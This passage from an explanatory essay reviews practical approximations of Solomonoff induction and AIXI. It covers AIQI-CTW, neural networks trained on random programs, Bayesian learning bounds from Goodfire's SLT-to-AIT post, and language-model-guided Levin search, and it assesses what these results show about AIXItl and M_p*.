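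They also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting as the predictor. They ran it eight times on each of three problems: biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time, mainly because it needs no tree search and can therefore complete far more cycles. But they gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 200 simulations per action in rock-paper-scissors and 40 in the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 5,000 and 500 for near-optimal play. AIQI-CTW used N = H, which the theorem does not allow, so its results do not test the guarantee.

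### Neural networks trained on random programs

Context tree weighting is fast because its hypotheses are simple. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to keep a wide range of programs as hypotheses and do most of the computing in advance. They ran random programs and trained neural networks to predict their output one symbol at a time.

The toy example with programs A, B and C shows why this could work. If coin tosses choose the programs, A, B and C come up in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. All three print 010101, and then A prints a 0 while the others print a 1. A network trained on many such outputs minimizes the usual measure of error by predicting a 0 with probability 32/41. Solomonoff induction restricted to these programs makes the same prediction, although the network never computes the programs' weights.

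Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in the training data converge to a universal mixture if the limits on program length, running time and output length all go to infinity. Extending this result to the network requires assuming that it can represent the mixture and that training finds it, which they call unrealistic. With finite limits, the target is a time-limited mixture of the kind that Hutter accepts for prediction. They also prove that almost any computable way of sampling programs, not just fair coin tosses, gives a universal mixture for some universal machine, provided every program keeps a positive probability. Better sampling made interesting programs 137 times more common in their programming language.

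The programs could use seven kinds of instruction and 200 memory cells, ran for at most 1,000 steps, and printed up to 256 symbols. A program that printed all 256 used fewer than four steps per symbol on average, so the data contain nothing that takes long to compute. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five types of network in three sizes, including transformers (the type behind current language models) and LSTMs, an older type that reads its input in order. They trained separate networks on each of three data sources.

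- **Random context trees.** Context tree weighting is the optimal predictor for these data. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it on sequences of the training length.
- **Fifteen algorithmic tasks**, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.
- **Random programs.** Larger networks generally made smaller errors, and all the networks beat a limit calculated from the lengths of the programs that generated the data.

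The first result is the most informative because the best possible score is known. For random programs, there is only an upper limit on Solomonoff induction's error, which Grau-Moya and colleagues describe as loose. This limit is the error a mixture would make if its only contribution came from the generating program, slightly shortened. A good imitation has to beat the limit, but beating it does not show how close the imitation is to Solomonoff induction.

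Networks trained on random programs also did better than random guessing on the other two kinds of data, though they were only slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions became much worse, while the LSTMs did better. A predictor that had learned the rules behind the data would not get worse on longer sequences in this way. Putnam's argument also applies to trained networks.

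### Bayesian learning over network parameters

The networks in these experiments learned from program outputs. *From SLT to AIT*, a post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, examines whether neural network learning resembles induction over programs whatever the data. It starts with a computable form of induction that gives equal weight to all bit strings of a fixed length and runs each as a program with limited time and memory.

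Simple programs still have an advantage. If a program uses only its first k bits and ignores the rest, a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings behave the same way. The total prediction error, measured in bits, is therefore at most k more than that of the k-bit program. This bound holds for every program within the limits, and no program needs a proof. The inputs do not have to come from a fixed distribution, so the bound also covers a predictor that learns from outdoor photographs and then has to classify indoor ones.

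The same argument works if numerical parameters replace bit strings. Suppose a network has some good setting of its parameters, and a fraction F of all settings give probabilities within ε bits of that setting's on every possible input. After n examples, Bayesian learning has made a total error of at most

(error of the good setting) + n · ε + log₂(1/F).

If F is 2^(−1000), ε is 0.001 and n is 100,000, the extra error is at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per example. A function that many parameter settings produce has a large F, just as a short program accounts for many bit strings.

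The theorem assumes exact Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings, starting from a uniform distribution. It does not cover ordinary training, which follows a single path to one setting. It also leaves open whether large values of F belong to functions with short programs. Goodfire states two conjectures about this. The first, which it considers probably true in some form, is that bounded induction over programs predicts almost as well as Bayesian learning on any network the induction has the resources to simulate. The second is the converse, which is probably false in general because the definition of a network used here includes even families of polynomials. The converse might hold for networks that can simulate a computer, but an attempt to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps failed. The post therefore proves that the two kinds of learning have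 error bounds of the same form, but does not establish that they favour the same hypotheses.

### Levin search with a language model

A trained network can also guide the search for programs. A language model that writes code assigns each program p a probability q(p), and Levin search can use q(p) instead of 2^(−ℓ(p)) as the program's share of the time. If p solves the problem, the search takes at most time⁺(p, x) / q(p) steps, not counting the time to run the model.

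If the model assigns a 40-bit program a probability of 2^(−20), the limit falls by a factor of about a million. So training on earlier solutions has the same effect as Solomonoff's proposal to build new programs from references to old ones.

The model cannot speed up the search for every program, since the probabilities add up to at most 1. At most about a million programs can have a share of 2^(−20) or more, and a program that the model gives probability 0 never runs. Giving half the time to ordinary Levin search restores the original guarantee to within a factor of 2. But the search still needs a quick way to check answers, and the calculation does not show that a particular model gives useful programs a high probability.

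### What success says about AIXItl and M_p*

None of the agents or networks tested here searches for proofs, so their results are not evidence for the distinctive parts of AIXItl and M_p*. Veness and colleagues discuss both algorithms as a separate line of work and call them impractical in general.

MC-AIXI-CTW would not qualify as a policy for AIXItl if it used its own estimates as claims. AIXItl requires a proof that a claim never exceeds the expected reward under ξ, and an average over random simulations can be too high by chance. With a fixed random seed and a fixed number of simulations, MC-AIXI-CTW could serve as the p* of M_p*, but M_p* would at best compute the same actions faster.

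The results support combining a mixture over simple models with planning, which is the idea MC-AIXI-CTW shares with AIXI. They support the mixture more strongly than the planning, given how well the simpler planner did. But they are limited evidence for the *universal* mixture, because context tree weighting has its own theory, which needs no mixture over all programs. And as Sterkenburg objects, calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff induction does not explain why it works.

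Evidence for AIXItl would require an experiment in which its proof search finds a policy that outperforms an agent like MC-AIXI-CTW given the same computing time. Veness and colleagues note that brute-force universal learning is feasible in tiny domains, but the proofs do not become correspondingly shorter, so AIXItl's setup would take far too long even there.
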